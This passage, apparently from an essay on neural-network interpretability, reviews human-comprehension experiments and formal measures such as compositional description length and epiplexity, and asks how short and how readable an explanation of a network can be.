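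Keeping the components for both inputs should not change either output. If it does, the two explanations may each be correct but misleading when combined. The researchers do not know how strictly a decomposition must meet this condition for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the model. The condition does not limit the length of the combined explanation.

### A manual as long as the network

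A commenter on an AI safety forum argued that a full explanation of a network probably can't be much shorter than the network itself. If so, a 10-terabyte model would need a manual of about 10 terabytes. *Moby-Dick* takes up about a megabyte, so the manual would be as long as 10 million copies of it. The commenter guessed that using human concepts might shorten the manual by a factor of 100, leaving 100,000 books. At 14 hours per book and eight hours of reading a day, a person would need about 480 years to read them.

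This estimate assumes that a network wastes little of its capacity. If many of the digits in its weights are noise that hardly affects the output, a manual could leave them out. Nobody has measured the factor of 100 either. The true figure might be much higher, but it would have to be a million to reduce the manual to ten books.

Someone replied that people may not need to understand the whole manual. Checking a model for deception, for example, might require understanding only 0.0001% of it, which would be 10 megabytes, or ten books, even without the saving from human concepts. That percentage is also a guess, and somebody would still have to find the relevant part of the network. The same reply conceded that other uses might require understanding almost all of the manual.

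The other suggestion was that AI systems could do most of the reading. The first commenter agreed that this was plausible and probably necessary for a full explanation, but wanted people to acknowledge that a "short" or "sparse" description can still be enormous. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that human labels for features were generally more reliable than automated ones, though newer AI systems may do better.

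An AI system that had processed the manual could write a few pages about whatever a person wanted to know. This would give the person a readable account of one case at a time, but not of the whole network. They could check those pages by changing the network and seeing whether it behaved as predicted. Important omissions would be harder to find, because the person would not know what to test.

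## Experiments on length and human comprehension

So far, most judgements of whether a description of a network is readable have come from the person who wrote it. Controlled experiments with other readers have used simpler material, such as price formulas, lists of rules and short computer programs. Short descriptions did better in some of these experiments and long ones in others, partly because some measured how well readers performed and others measured which descriptions they preferred.

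*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes comprehensibility from plausibility. One model is more *comprehensible* than another, for a given task, if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. For example, anyone could apply the rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones, but few people would accept it.

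### Categories with short definitions

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman tested whether people learn a category more easily if it has a short definition. Participants saw pictures of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. A screen showed every possible amoeba for 10 to 20 seconds, sorted into examples and non-examples of a species. The amoebas then appeared one at a time, and participants said which ones belonged to the species. The experiment measured performance on 41 types of category, with 215 participants.

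A category's length is the number of feature mentions in the shortest formula that defines it using only "and", "or" and "not". With three features there are eight possible amoebas. If four of them belong to the species, listing those four takes 12 mentions, but most such categories have a shorter formula. These four-member categories fall into six types, which psychologists had already studied in 1961.

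| Type | Amoebas that belong | Length in Feldman's paper | A shorter formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | those without a | 1 | |
| 2 | those with both a and b, or neither | 4 | |
| 3 | those without a if c is absent, or without b if c is present | 6 | (not a and not c) or (not b and c): 4 |
| 4 | those with at most one of a, b and c | 6 | (not a and not both b and c) or (not b and not c): 5 |
| 5 | those that have a exactly when they have both b and c | 6 | |
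| 6 | those with an even number of a, b and c | 10 | |

In the 1961 study, type 1 was the easiest and type 2 came next. Types 3, 4 and 5 were about equally hard, and type 6 was the hardest. Feldman points out that his lengths predict this order exactly. But he used approximate methods to find his formulas, and types 3 and 4 have shorter formulas than the ones he found, as the last column shows. With its shorter formula, type 3 is as short as type 2, although people find it harder. The lengths also depend on the language: with a single word for "an even number of", type 6 would take three mentions, fewer than type 3.

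In Feldman's experiments, people made more mistakes as the formulas got longer. They also did better when fewer than half of the objects belonged to the category. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in performance. The second factor may explain why people learn "a and b" more easily than "a or b", although both formulas have a length of two. Of the four combinations of a and b, one satisfies "a and b", while three satisfy "a or b". *Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) later reported that a theory based on minimum description length gave a good account of how well people learned other categories, including highly irregular ones.

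These results support the idea that people find compressible things easier to learn. However, Feldman's participants saw pictures and had to find their own way to remember them; they never read a formula. The experiment also compares different categories, whereas someone explaining a network has to choose between different descriptions of the same thing.

### Formulas with two inputs or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) came closer to that choice. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. One version of the model used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, while the other used eight inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the apartment's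 details and the model's prediction. For ordinary apartments, both versions showed participants the same rounded prediction.

In the first experiment, 998 people had a model to help them. After practising on ten apartments, they guessed what the model would predict for ten more. Errors were smallest among people who saw the two-input formula and largest among those who saw the eight-input formula, who did worse than people who saw no formula. The researchers noticed this last difference only after looking at the data, but it appeared again in their second experiment, with 750 new participants.

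So a short formula helped people predict the model, but people given a long one predicted it less well than people given no formula. The eight-input formula requires eight multiplications instead of two, and people without a formula could still use the prices they had seen during practice.

The researchers also tested whether participants could tell when the model was wrong. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw a formula gave estimates closer to this price than those who did not. The number of inputs did not seem to matter much, so even the short formula, which helped people predict the model's prices, made them worse at correcting its errors.

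One possible reason is that people who could predict the model well had just written down a price that was too high, which influenced their own estimate. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made a difference. But people with the formula still did worse in the fourth experiment, which did not ask anyone to predict the model. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, the difference between the groups largely disappeared. This suggests the formula had drawn people's attention away from the apartment.

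The formula described the model correctly, but the model was wrong about the apartment, so this task differs from finding an error in a description. Checking a neural network for bad decisions is a similar task.

Participants' stated confidence in the model did not reliably predict their behaviour. In the first experiment, people with the two-input formula said they trusted the model's predictions slightly more than people with eight inputs and no formula did, but both groups followed the model equally closely.

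### Lines, new concepts and repetition

A description with eight inputs is longer than one with two, but it is also harder to follow for several reasons at once. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these effects. They wrote sets of rules about what imaginary aliens like to eat or which medicines they need, so nobody could know the answers from experience. Under one rule, an alien that was calm, or was nodding while it was sunny, wanted either spices or vegetables with grains.

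Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept 367 after excluding those who failed the practice questions or took too long. Participants answered three kinds of question, in which they recommended something for an alien, checked somebody else's recommendation, or said whether a change in the alien's situation would make a difference. The researchers measured speed and accuracy, and asked participants how easy each set of rules was to use.

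The table shows how many seconds each change added to the average correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts had by far the largest effect per item. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The effect of repetition was small enough to be due to chance. None of the changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers told people to put accuracy first, so difficult rules mainly made them slower.

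Part of the difference between lines and concepts comes from the design. A reader could scan an extra line and skip it if it did not apply, but the researchers made every question require every concept. The distinction between optional and required material is useful in itself, because two descriptions of the same length can differ greatly in how much a reader needs to answer one question.

Lage and colleagues found that people were faster when a concept's whole definition appeared inside each rule than when the concept was defined separately and given a name, even though this made the lines longer. They had expected the names to help, and suggest that separate definitions made the rules harder to scan. People also had little time to benefit from the names, because each concept appeared only twice in a set of rules and the next question was about a different alien. The names might help someone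 who used the same concepts for a week, but the experiment could not show this.

People mostly gave higher ratings to the rules they worked with faster, and they preferred shorter rules with fewer concepts. But participants who finished sooner earned more per hour, which may be why they preferred those rules.

### Longer names in computer code

In the leap-year example, longer names such as "fourth_century" seemed to make a rule easier to follow. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (2017), tested such names on 72 professional programmers with an average of 14 years' experience. Each programmer looked for mistakes in 15-line functions. The names in a function were either full words (such as "request"), abbreviations (such as "rqs"), or single letters assigned in alphabetical order. The code was otherwise the same.

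Programmers worked 19% faster with full words than with letters or abbreviations. There was no significant difference between letters and abbreviations, although abbreviations are longer, so the benefit seems to come from meaning rather than length. The study measured performance, but only among people who succeeded, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed to find a mistake after three attempts.

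Hofmeister and colleagues give an example of how words can help as variable names. A login function should compare the username with the stored username and the password with the stored password. The last comparison is `p == u1` in one version and `password == user` in the other. Both mistakenly compare a password with a username, but the mistake is easier to notice in the second.

Schankin, Berger and Holt, in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, compared short names with longer, more descriptive ones. The 88 Java programmers in the study found semantic mistakes about 14% faster with the longer names. The advantage disappeared when they looked for syntax mistakes, such as a missing bracket, which they could find without understanding the code. It was also clear only among more experienced programmers, so names may help mainly by reminding readers of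 things they already know.

Short names can carry meaning. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021), a summary of research for programmers, describes a survey in which people strongly associated certain letters with particular types and meanings. Hofmeister and colleagues avoided such associations by assigning letters alphabetically, so their result may exaggerate how much letters chosen by a programmer would hinder comprehension.

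A search for the shortest program would remove the extra letters in "password", yet full words like this reduced the time that people needed.

These findings do not contradict those of Lage and colleagues, because a name can replace an explanation only if the reader already knows what it refers to. Programmers already know what a password is, whereas participants had to learn the new concepts in the alien rules from their definitions.

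### Rules that people prefer

Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people which of two rules they found more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. They collected 2,958 judgements from 390 people in five experiments. The main test of length used 1,002 of these, on 158 pairs of rules about mushrooms, films, traffic accidents and the quality of life in cities. The two rules in a pair had similar accuracy and covered a similar number of cases. Nobody had to apply a rule to a new case, so the test measured only preference.

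The researchers calculated a correlation between length and plausibility, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that people always found the longer rule more plausible. The correlation was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities. The values for traffic and films, 0.05 and −0.01, were too small to distinguish from chance. People therefore showed no general preference for short rules, and in two of the four topics they tended to prefer long ones.

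Some of this preference may come from misunderstanding the word "and". In ordinary English, an invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one of the two. Someone who reads a rule this way might think that adding a condition makes it apply to more cases. In a second experiment, participants first had to pass questions about the logical meaning of "and". The correlation fell to −0.03 for cities and 0.28 for mushrooms. But these questions excluded many more people, including 44% of those who attempted the mushroom task, so the participants in the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

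Extra detail can also make a claim sound more likely while making it less likely. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former student activist. Most of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

A preference for longer rules is sometimes reasonable, though. The rule "an animal with a trunk is an elephant" is enough to recognise an elephant in a zoo, but someone who has only this rule cannot predict that the animal will also have big ears and thick grey skin. A longer rule that lists these features is unnecessary for recognising elephants but better for describing them.

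Earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether shorter models are easier to understand, and Fürnkranz and colleagues think this is partly because the studies measured different things. Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people answered questions more slowly and less accurately with larger models. Allahyari and Lavesson, also in 2011, asked 100 students which of two models was easier to understand. The students favoured larger models for labour agreements, a subject they were expected to know about, but smaller ones for contact lenses. Kononenko reported in 1993 that doctors rejected some rules as too short. The clearest evidence for smaller models comes from tests of performance, while the evidence for larger ones comes mostly from people's opinions.

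### The cognitive window

A short description can be hard to use even when the reader understands every word of it. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention a joke by the cartoonist Randall Munroe about directions in which a driver turns left at every junction unless the new road's number is prime or the road is named after a president. The directions are easy to memorise, but to follow them the driver has to work out at junctions whether a road's number is prime.

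Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, treat learning a description and using it as separate burdens. They define the effect of an explanation as

E = accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy after learning without it.

The explanation is beneficial if E is positive and harmful if E is negative. Their *cognitive window*, the range in which they expect an explanation to help, has two limits.

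**The hypothesis space.** Ai and colleagues assume that people learn rules by searching through a set of possible ones. Suppose there are m templates for a rule, each with one conclusion and up to j conditions, and p concepts that can fill the gaps. That gives at most m × p^(1+j) possible rules. If everyone in a group H can understand at most n rules of a program P, the limit for the group is

B(P, H) = m^n × p^((1+j)n).

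They predict that an explanation from a larger space will be harmful. They estimated n = 4 for a group of students. Four templates, two concepts and up to two conditions give 32 possible rules, so the limit is 32^4, or about a million programs.

This amounts to a limit on description length. Choosing one of 32 rules takes five bits, so four rules take 20 bits. The strategy for winning the game in three moves has seven rules when written out in full, which take 35 bits in the same code.

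Ai and colleagues also count the symbols a person would have to keep track of while applying the rules. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, one for each square and one for the board as a whole. A single move counts as 34, because it involves the old board, the new board and a few other symbols. A program's total is the sum over all the steps needed to answer a question.

They compare this total with the total for a program that uses as few given concepts as possible. If the explanation's total is not lower, they predict it will not help. They call their measure a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, but it grows with the number of steps, as running time does.

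### Two programs for noughts and crosses

Ai and colleagues use programs learned by two systems, MIGO and MIPlain. Both express a strategy as logical rules. MIGO's program needs only the concepts of a legal move and a won game. MIPlain also has the concept of a *pair*, which is two marks by the same player in a line whose third square is empty.

| | MIGO | MIPlain |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the program | 6 | 8, plus the concept of a pair |
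| How to win in two moves | Move so that your opponent cannot win at once, and you can win after any reply | Move so that you have exactly two pairs and your opponent has none |
| Role in the experiment | A standard for comparing costs | The source of the explanations |

The numbers of the magic square can label the squares of the board. Suppose you hold 4 and 8 and your opponent holds 9 and 3. If you take 6, you will have two pairs, because 5 would complete 4, 5, 6 and 1 would complete 8, 1, 6. Your opponent has none, so the move wins by MIPlain's rule.

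To reach the same conclusion with MIGO's rule, you imagine your opponent taking each of squares 1, 2, 5 and 7. You check that none of these moves wins, and after each one you look for a winning square among the remaining three. With MIPlain's rule, you only check the eight lines of a single board. MIPlain's program is longer, but Ai and colleagues calculate that it takes less work to apply when the win is two or three moves away. For a win in one move, you just look for a winning square with either program, so MIPlain has no advantage.

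Participants in the experiment saw explanations only from MIPlain's program, which the researchers had translated into English and illustrated with pictures of the board. The experiment can therefore show whether MIPlain's explanations helped, but not whether people would have done worse with MIGO's shorter program.

### When explanations made people worse

Ai and colleagues first tried ordinary noughts and crosses with university students, schoolchildren and people recruited online. The explanations had no consistent effect, which the researchers attribute partly to adults' experience with the game. The researchers then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Players take territories on three islands and win by controlling either a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses, but the layout hides this.

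All participants learned the rules and the concept of a pair. They chose the best move in 15 positions, studied nine more, and then chose moves in another 15. While studying, everyone learned which moves were correct, but only one group also saw the explanations.

The main analysis included 58 people with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group. The effect of the explanations depended on how far away the win was.

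- **One move:** the explanations made no significant difference.
- **Two moves:** people who had seen the explanations did better than people who had learned without them (p = 0.028).
- **Three moves:** people who had seen the explanations did worse afterwards (p = 0.005).

The paper's abstract says that explanations outside the window led to significantly worse results than learning unaided. But for wins in three moves, the reported test seems to compare the aided group with its own earlier score rather than with the unaided group. Both groups had started at the same level. A separate sample of university students was too small to settle the question, because the analysis included only nine people, two of whom had learned without explanations.

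These results fit the cognitive window. The rule for winning in one move saves no work, while the rule for winning in two is short and takes little work to apply. The rule for winning in three exceeds the limit on what people can learn, so they may have remembered only part of it.

The support for the window is weaker than it seems, because Ai and colleagues used the same experiment to estimate the limits and to test whether exceeding them was harmful. They estimated the limits from what the participants wrote about their strategies, and put them at two rules for people recruited online and four for students. A stronger test would set the limits with one group of people and use them to predict the results of another.

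Winning in three moves has a longer explanation than winning in two, but it is also a harder problem that requires a player to think further ahead. Giving people a longer and a shorter explanation of the same strategy would have tested whether length caused the harm. The result for one-move wins is also weak evidence about the effort of execution, since a study with 29 people in each group could easily miss a small benefit.

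The written answers show that people can also perform better than they can explain. Nobody in any group gave a good description of how to win in three moves. Yet the students who had seen the explanations chose the right move in 74% of the three-move positions that they described poorly. A test that required a correct description would have missed this ability.

### Applying the results to networks

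These experiments used much smaller descriptions than researchers need for a language model. The alien rules had at most ten lines apart from definitions, and the functions had 15. Even a pruned attribution graph for one prompt is usually much larger, and specialists can take hours to understand it. A limit found for seven logical rules may not apply to a graph that somebody can study all afternoon with notes.

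The extra time that new concepts take is more likely to carry over to neural networks. The sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 had about 65 active features per token. If each one took an extra six seconds, as in the alien experiments, they would add six and a half minutes for a single token. This is only an illustration, because Lage and colleagues never tested more than five concepts. Familiar features would take less time, and features nobody has a word for would probably take much more.

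The programming studies suggest that good labels could make descriptions easier to understand. But "password" was an accurate name, and researchers can mislabel a feature, as they did with the one that seemed to represent any sum ending in 5. A reader who trusts a wrong label may work faster and make worse predictions. Schankin and colleagues' result also suggests that labels will help experts more than beginners.

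The difference between preference and performance affects how we should read researchers' reports of their own success. When Anthropic's researchers called the insight from some attribution graphs satisfying, they were judging something closer to plausibility than to comprehensibility. The experiments in which they changed a feature and checked the result are better evidence of success.

The alien rules were correct by definition, so anyone who applied them properly got the right answer. Lage and colleagues note that a set of rules can also approximate a neural network near one input. A reader can apply such rules perfectly and still be wrong about the network. A test of comprehension therefore has to compare the reader's answers with what the network does, not only with what the description implies.

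## Adding the reader's effort to the length

In the experiments with alien rules, a new concept slowed people down far more than an extra line did. A bit count doesn't reflect this difference if the concept and the line are equally long. One fix is to keep the bit count and add a second term for the reader's effort.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, call the sum of the two terms compositional description length:

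L(M, I) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I).

M is a network divided into parts, and I is a method for describing what the parts do in human terms. *Representation complexity*, L_rep, is the number of bits needed to state what each part computes and how the parts connect. *Interpretation complexity*, L_int, is the number of bits needed to link those computations to concepts that a particular reader has. L_int can therefore differ greatly between two people who study the same diagram, even though L_rep is the same for both.

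Anyone who has both the divided network and the method can work out the explanation, so the shortest version of the explanation can't be longer than the sum. But the sum is only an upper limit, so lowering it doesn't always shorten the explanation. For example, the shortest explanation could stay at 700 bits while the limit falls from 1,200 to 900.

Gauderis and colleagues fix a tolerance in advance and require the explanation to contain enough detail to reconstruct what each part of the network computes to within that tolerance. Without this rule, "a mathematical function" would be an acceptable description of any part, since it is true and very short.

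### When a shorter version is better

Suppose that somebody divides the same network into different parts without changing its behaviour. Gauderis and colleagues call the new version M′ compressive if its representation complexity is no higher than before. Under their *parsimony criterion*, a compressive version is an improvement if it saves at least as many bits in representation as it adds in interpretation:

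L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′, I) − L_int(M, I).

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Version | Representation | Interpretation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| A | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| B | 500 | 900 | 1,400 |

Version A shortens the representation by 400 bits and adds 100 bits of reader's effort, so it passes. Version B shortens the representation by 500 bits but adds 700 bits of effort, so it fails. A researcher who could measure only the representation would choose B because it is the shortest. B might be short but hard to read if it packed several concepts into each part, as a network does in superposition.

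Gauderis and colleagues calculate the first term for a small classifier that reads 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. They allow 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection.

- As a single block, the classifier has 256 weights and takes 2,096 bits.
- Split into three parts, it has 208 weights and takes 1,824 bits. The part that scores colours also reads some of the results that the classifier uses to recognise animals.
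- Without that link, it has 200 weights and takes 1,744 bits.

The last step saves 80 bits, 64 from eight fewer weights and 16 from one fewer connection. Gauderis and colleagues say that separating colours from animals does not make the parts harder to interpret, so the new version passes. That is plausible, but they give no figure for interpretation complexity in any of the three versions.

### A code that matches the reader

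Researchers can avoid measuring the second term if they choose the code for the first one carefully. They can give shorter codewords to descriptions that they expect people to understand, such as those with few connections or a clear hierarchy. Gauderis and colleagues call a code *comonotonic* if a description that is no longer than another is also no harder to interpret:

L_rep(M′) ≤ L_rep(M) implies L_int(M′, I) ≤ L_int(M, I).

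With such a code, every compressive version passes the parsimony criterion, because it adds nothing to the second term.

The code in the table isn't comonotonic, since A and B are both shorter than the original but harder to interpret. To make it comonotonic, we would have to change the lengths so that the original was the shortest, followed by A and then B, for example 600, 700 and 1,100 bits. Neither A nor B would then be compressive, and a search for a shorter version would keep the original.

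We could choose those lengths only because the table already gave the interpretation complexities. So the guarantee is correct, but it assumes the code orders descriptions as the reader would. Someone who knew that order could pick the clearest description without counting bits.

In practice, researchers have to guess the order, and reasonable guesses can be wrong. Lage and colleagues, for example, expected named concepts to make the alien rules easier to use, but the names made people slower.

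Gauderis and colleagues reply that their results do not depend on explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of a network's important behaviour. They argue that if the conjecture is false for some network, a search with a comonotonic code will find no shorter version, and researchers can then conclude that the parts have no simpler interpretation.

This reply is right if the code is comonotonic and the search is thorough. If the code is wrong, the search may find something like version B, and the researchers will think it has succeeded. A failed search is also hard to interpret, because a better search might have found a shorter version.

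Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have made more progress on representation complexity than on interpretation complexity. Nobody can apply the parsimony criterion to a real network until someone measures the network's interpretation complexity. Researchers have suggested using response times, ordinary language or limits on computation to account for the reader's effort, but only response times come from tests with people.

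### Response times

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used response times to choose between models. They look for the model M that maximises

p(X|M) × p(M),

where p(X|M) measures how well the model fits the data X. The other factor, p(M), is a *prior*, which expresses a preference among models before anyone looks at the data. Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a two-part code, in which −log2 p(M) is the length of the model. Lage and colleagues base the prior on how quickly people can work out what a model will predict, so the models that people use fastest have the shortest codewords.

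One method scores a model on each input by subtracting people's average response time from a set maximum. The model's prior probability is proportional to its average score over all inputs. Suppose the maximum is 60 seconds, and people take an average of 10 seconds with one model and 35 with another. The scores are 50 and 25, so the first model is twice as probable and its codeword is one bit shorter.

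One bit would make little difference if correcting a model's errors took thousands of bits. Lage and colleagues avoid this problem by treating all models above a certain accuracy as equally good, then choosing among them by response time.

They tested the method with decision trees, which are charts of questions that lead to a prediction. They trained 500 trees to predict whether mushrooms are edible and another 500 to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. A group of machine learning researchers answered eight questions about one tree, and a statistical model then used their response times to choose the next tree to test.

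Over ten rounds, the average response time fell to about the same level as for the trees that score best on standard measures of simplicity. Practice probably explains little of the drop, because one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster.

In the mushroom problem, the search selected a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, while in the income problem it selected one with the fewest features. If these results are typical, no single way of counting parts would match the reader's effort on every problem. But each search tested only ten trees with a small group of experts.

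Lage and colleagues also ran simulations in which one of four measures of simplicity stood in for human effort. The best model by one measure could rank far down by another. Calculating the correct measure on a few inputs often gave a better ranking than calculating the wrong one on many. A small test with people may therefore be more useful than an exact count of something other than effort, if people's response times are consistent enough. In a pilot with online workers, response times varied too much from person to person for the method to be worthwhile.

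The score has other limits. It rewards speed without accounting for whether people answered correctly, and it covers only one kind of question. In the alien experiments, people took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a change would matter than to make a recommendation. A prior based on one task could favor a model that is hard to use for another.

Because neural networks are usually too complex for people to work through by hand, Lage and colleagues propose giving people small decision trees that imitate the network near particular inputs, but they tested this only in simulations. People's response times would measure the effort of using the trees rather than the network. If the network gives the same answer everywhere around an input, there is nothing for a tree to imitate, and the input gets the maximum score. A network for which this is true of 90% of inputs would get at least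 90% of the maximum, however confusing people found the rest.

### Length in ordinary language

Testing people is slow, and their language already contains some information about what they find easy. English has short words for many things people often discuss, so a short English description probably uses familiar concepts. Someone on an AI safety forum suggested measuring a network's simplicity by how much English it takes to explain a given level of performance. For example, a language model might have a prediction loss of 2, and a 300-kilobyte manual might explain how to reach a loss of 2.5.

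An English description can be short because the reader supplies most of it. In *Occam's Razor*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone explaining the digits 0101010101 by saying, "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." The sentence has 47 characters, or about 47 bits at a common estimate of one bit per character of English. A program that simulated the lady would be enormous, because it would have to include a human mind and a theory of magic. The sentence can be short because the reader already has ideas about neighbours and witches.

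The two-part code still shows that the explanation is bad. Nobody can work out the digits from the accusation, so the sender has to add them, and the message takes 57 bits instead of 10. With a million alternating digits, the sender would still have to transmit all million. The instruction "Write 01 half a million times" would take about 30 bits, and the sender wouldn't have to add any digits.

The witch example is no reason to abandon English. Its built-in assumptions can be useful in daily life, where many events do have people behind them, but they are less reliable inside a neural network. If a researcher calls a feature "deception", readers will bring to it everything they know about deceptive people, including motives and plans that the network may not have. The word is short for every reader, but its usefulness depends on whether these expectations are true of the network.

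A fair calculation of L(D|H) would therefore use the predictions that readers make from the label, not the ones its author intended. Otherwise, the calculation treats knowledge that only the author has as if the label conveyed it.

### A reader with limited computing time

A description in familiar words can still take too long to work through, like the rule for perfect chess. Logical depth measures the computation behind a short description. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead set a limit on computation and then count bits. Consider all programs that can calculate the probability of any possible data within T steps, and can also generate samples within that time. P* is the program P in this set that minimises

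|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X with it. The *epiplexity* of X is the length of P*, which measures the structure that a reader with limited time can find. The *time-bounded entropy* of X is the average number of bits needed to encode X with P*, which measures what looks random to that reader. Together they give the length of a two-part code for that reader.

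A pseudorandom generator shows the effect of the limit. It turns a short random seed, say of 256 bits, into a million digits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. With unlimited time, a computer could find the seed by trying all of them, and describe the digits with the generator and 256 bits. For a computer with limited time, the digits have almost a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. (This assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.)

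Finzi and colleagues also compared cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify any of them. The researchers trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 steps.

| Rule | Progress during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
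|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | quick, then no more to learn | low | low |
| 30 | none | high | low |
| 54 | slow but continuing | medium | high |

The three rules are equally short, but they present very different problems to a reader who can't simply run them.

How much a computer can learn from the same information may also depend on the order in which it is presented. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games. They gave some models the moves followed by the final position, and others the final position followed by the moves. Putting the final position first produced higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, but only when the models had enough computing power. This may be because working out the final position from the moves is straightforward, while inferring the moves from the final position requires a richer understanding of the board.

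One way to estimate epiplexity is to add up how far the prediction loss is above its final value at each token during training. If the loss averages one bit per token above that value for 10 million tokens, the estimate is 10 million bits. A more rigorous method, in which one network learns from samples generated by another, usually gives an estimate several times smaller. The two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more epiplexity.

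Gauderis and colleagues suggest epiplexity as a direction for future work, because ordinary description length assumes unlimited computing power and so models people poorly. Epiplexity limits computing time, which would rule out the training script as an explanation of a network if the reader could not finish running it. The limit would also rule out the finished network for a person working by hand, who would need years to compute a single token. This reader would need a much simpler program, and anything that program failed to predict would count as random.

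But a computer with a time limit is still very different from a person. The definition limits the number of steps but not memory, so a program could use a table far too large for anyone to learn, as long as looking up an entry is quick. Finzi and colleagues concentrate on computation, though they say researchers could add a memory limit. The definition also doesn't distinguish between programs that meet the deadline, even if one takes a second and another takes all day.

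Some steps are also much harder for people than others, in ways that a simple count of a computer's operations would not predict. Most people can see three zeros in a row at a glance but need several seconds to multiply 37 by 58.

P* does not have to use human concepts either. Finzi and colleagues search only among neural networks because they cannot search through all programs. The best description they find for a reader with limited time is therefore another neural network, which people would have to interpret in turn. They designed epiplexity to help choose training data, so this is not a fault in their work.

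### Readers who learn

Any measure of effort also becomes outdated when the reader learns something. In the table of invented numbers, version B took 500 bits to represent and 900 to interpret. If a reader studied its concepts until interpretation took 300, B's total would fall to 800, lower than that of A or the original, even though the network and its description had not changed.

This is a strong objection to giving a description a permanent score for clarity, but effort can still be worth measuring. The reader only has to learn the concepts once, and may make up for that effort if the same concepts appear in many descriptions. Suppose that learning B's concepts takes effort equivalent to 1,000 bits. B saves this reader 100 bits compared with A, so ten descriptions of this kind make up for the effort of learning. For someone who only wants to understand one description, A takes less effort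 overall.

The argument relies on people being able to learn a machine's concepts, and some evidence from chess suggests that they can. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its internal activity that represented concepts, and kept only the concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that another AI system could learn.

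In the study that followed, four grandmasters first solved chess puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles. All four had won world championship titles, so they were among the best-prepared readers available.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
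| 3 | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

Each grandmaster saw between 36 and 48 puzzles in total. If each phase used a third of them, as the percentages suggest, the four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 52 afterwards. The fourth player would have solved only one more puzzle after the lessons than before.

Solving new puzzles tests comprehension, and the results are encouraging. But Schut and colleagues do not describe a control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or easier puzzles in the last phase. They also discuss a concept that was not learned. Because they chose concepts for being teachable, we can't tell how many of AlphaZero's other concepts the grandmasters could have learned. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search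 for meaningful new concepts to looking for a needle in a haystack.

The grandmasters learned each concept by studying example positions and moves. The most compact record of the concept was a list of numbers, which would have meant nothing to them. A beginner could have studied the same examples for hours and learned very little.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters could learn patterns from examples, but people who want to discuss a concept also need a name for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for machine concepts that people lack and for teaching human concepts to machines.

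A new word can keep readers from assuming too much. Researchers found a unit in a language model that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a name such as "sentiment_M", where M stands for machine, to remind people that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet discovered. The name is longer, but readers should be less likely to form false expectations from it than from a label like "deception".

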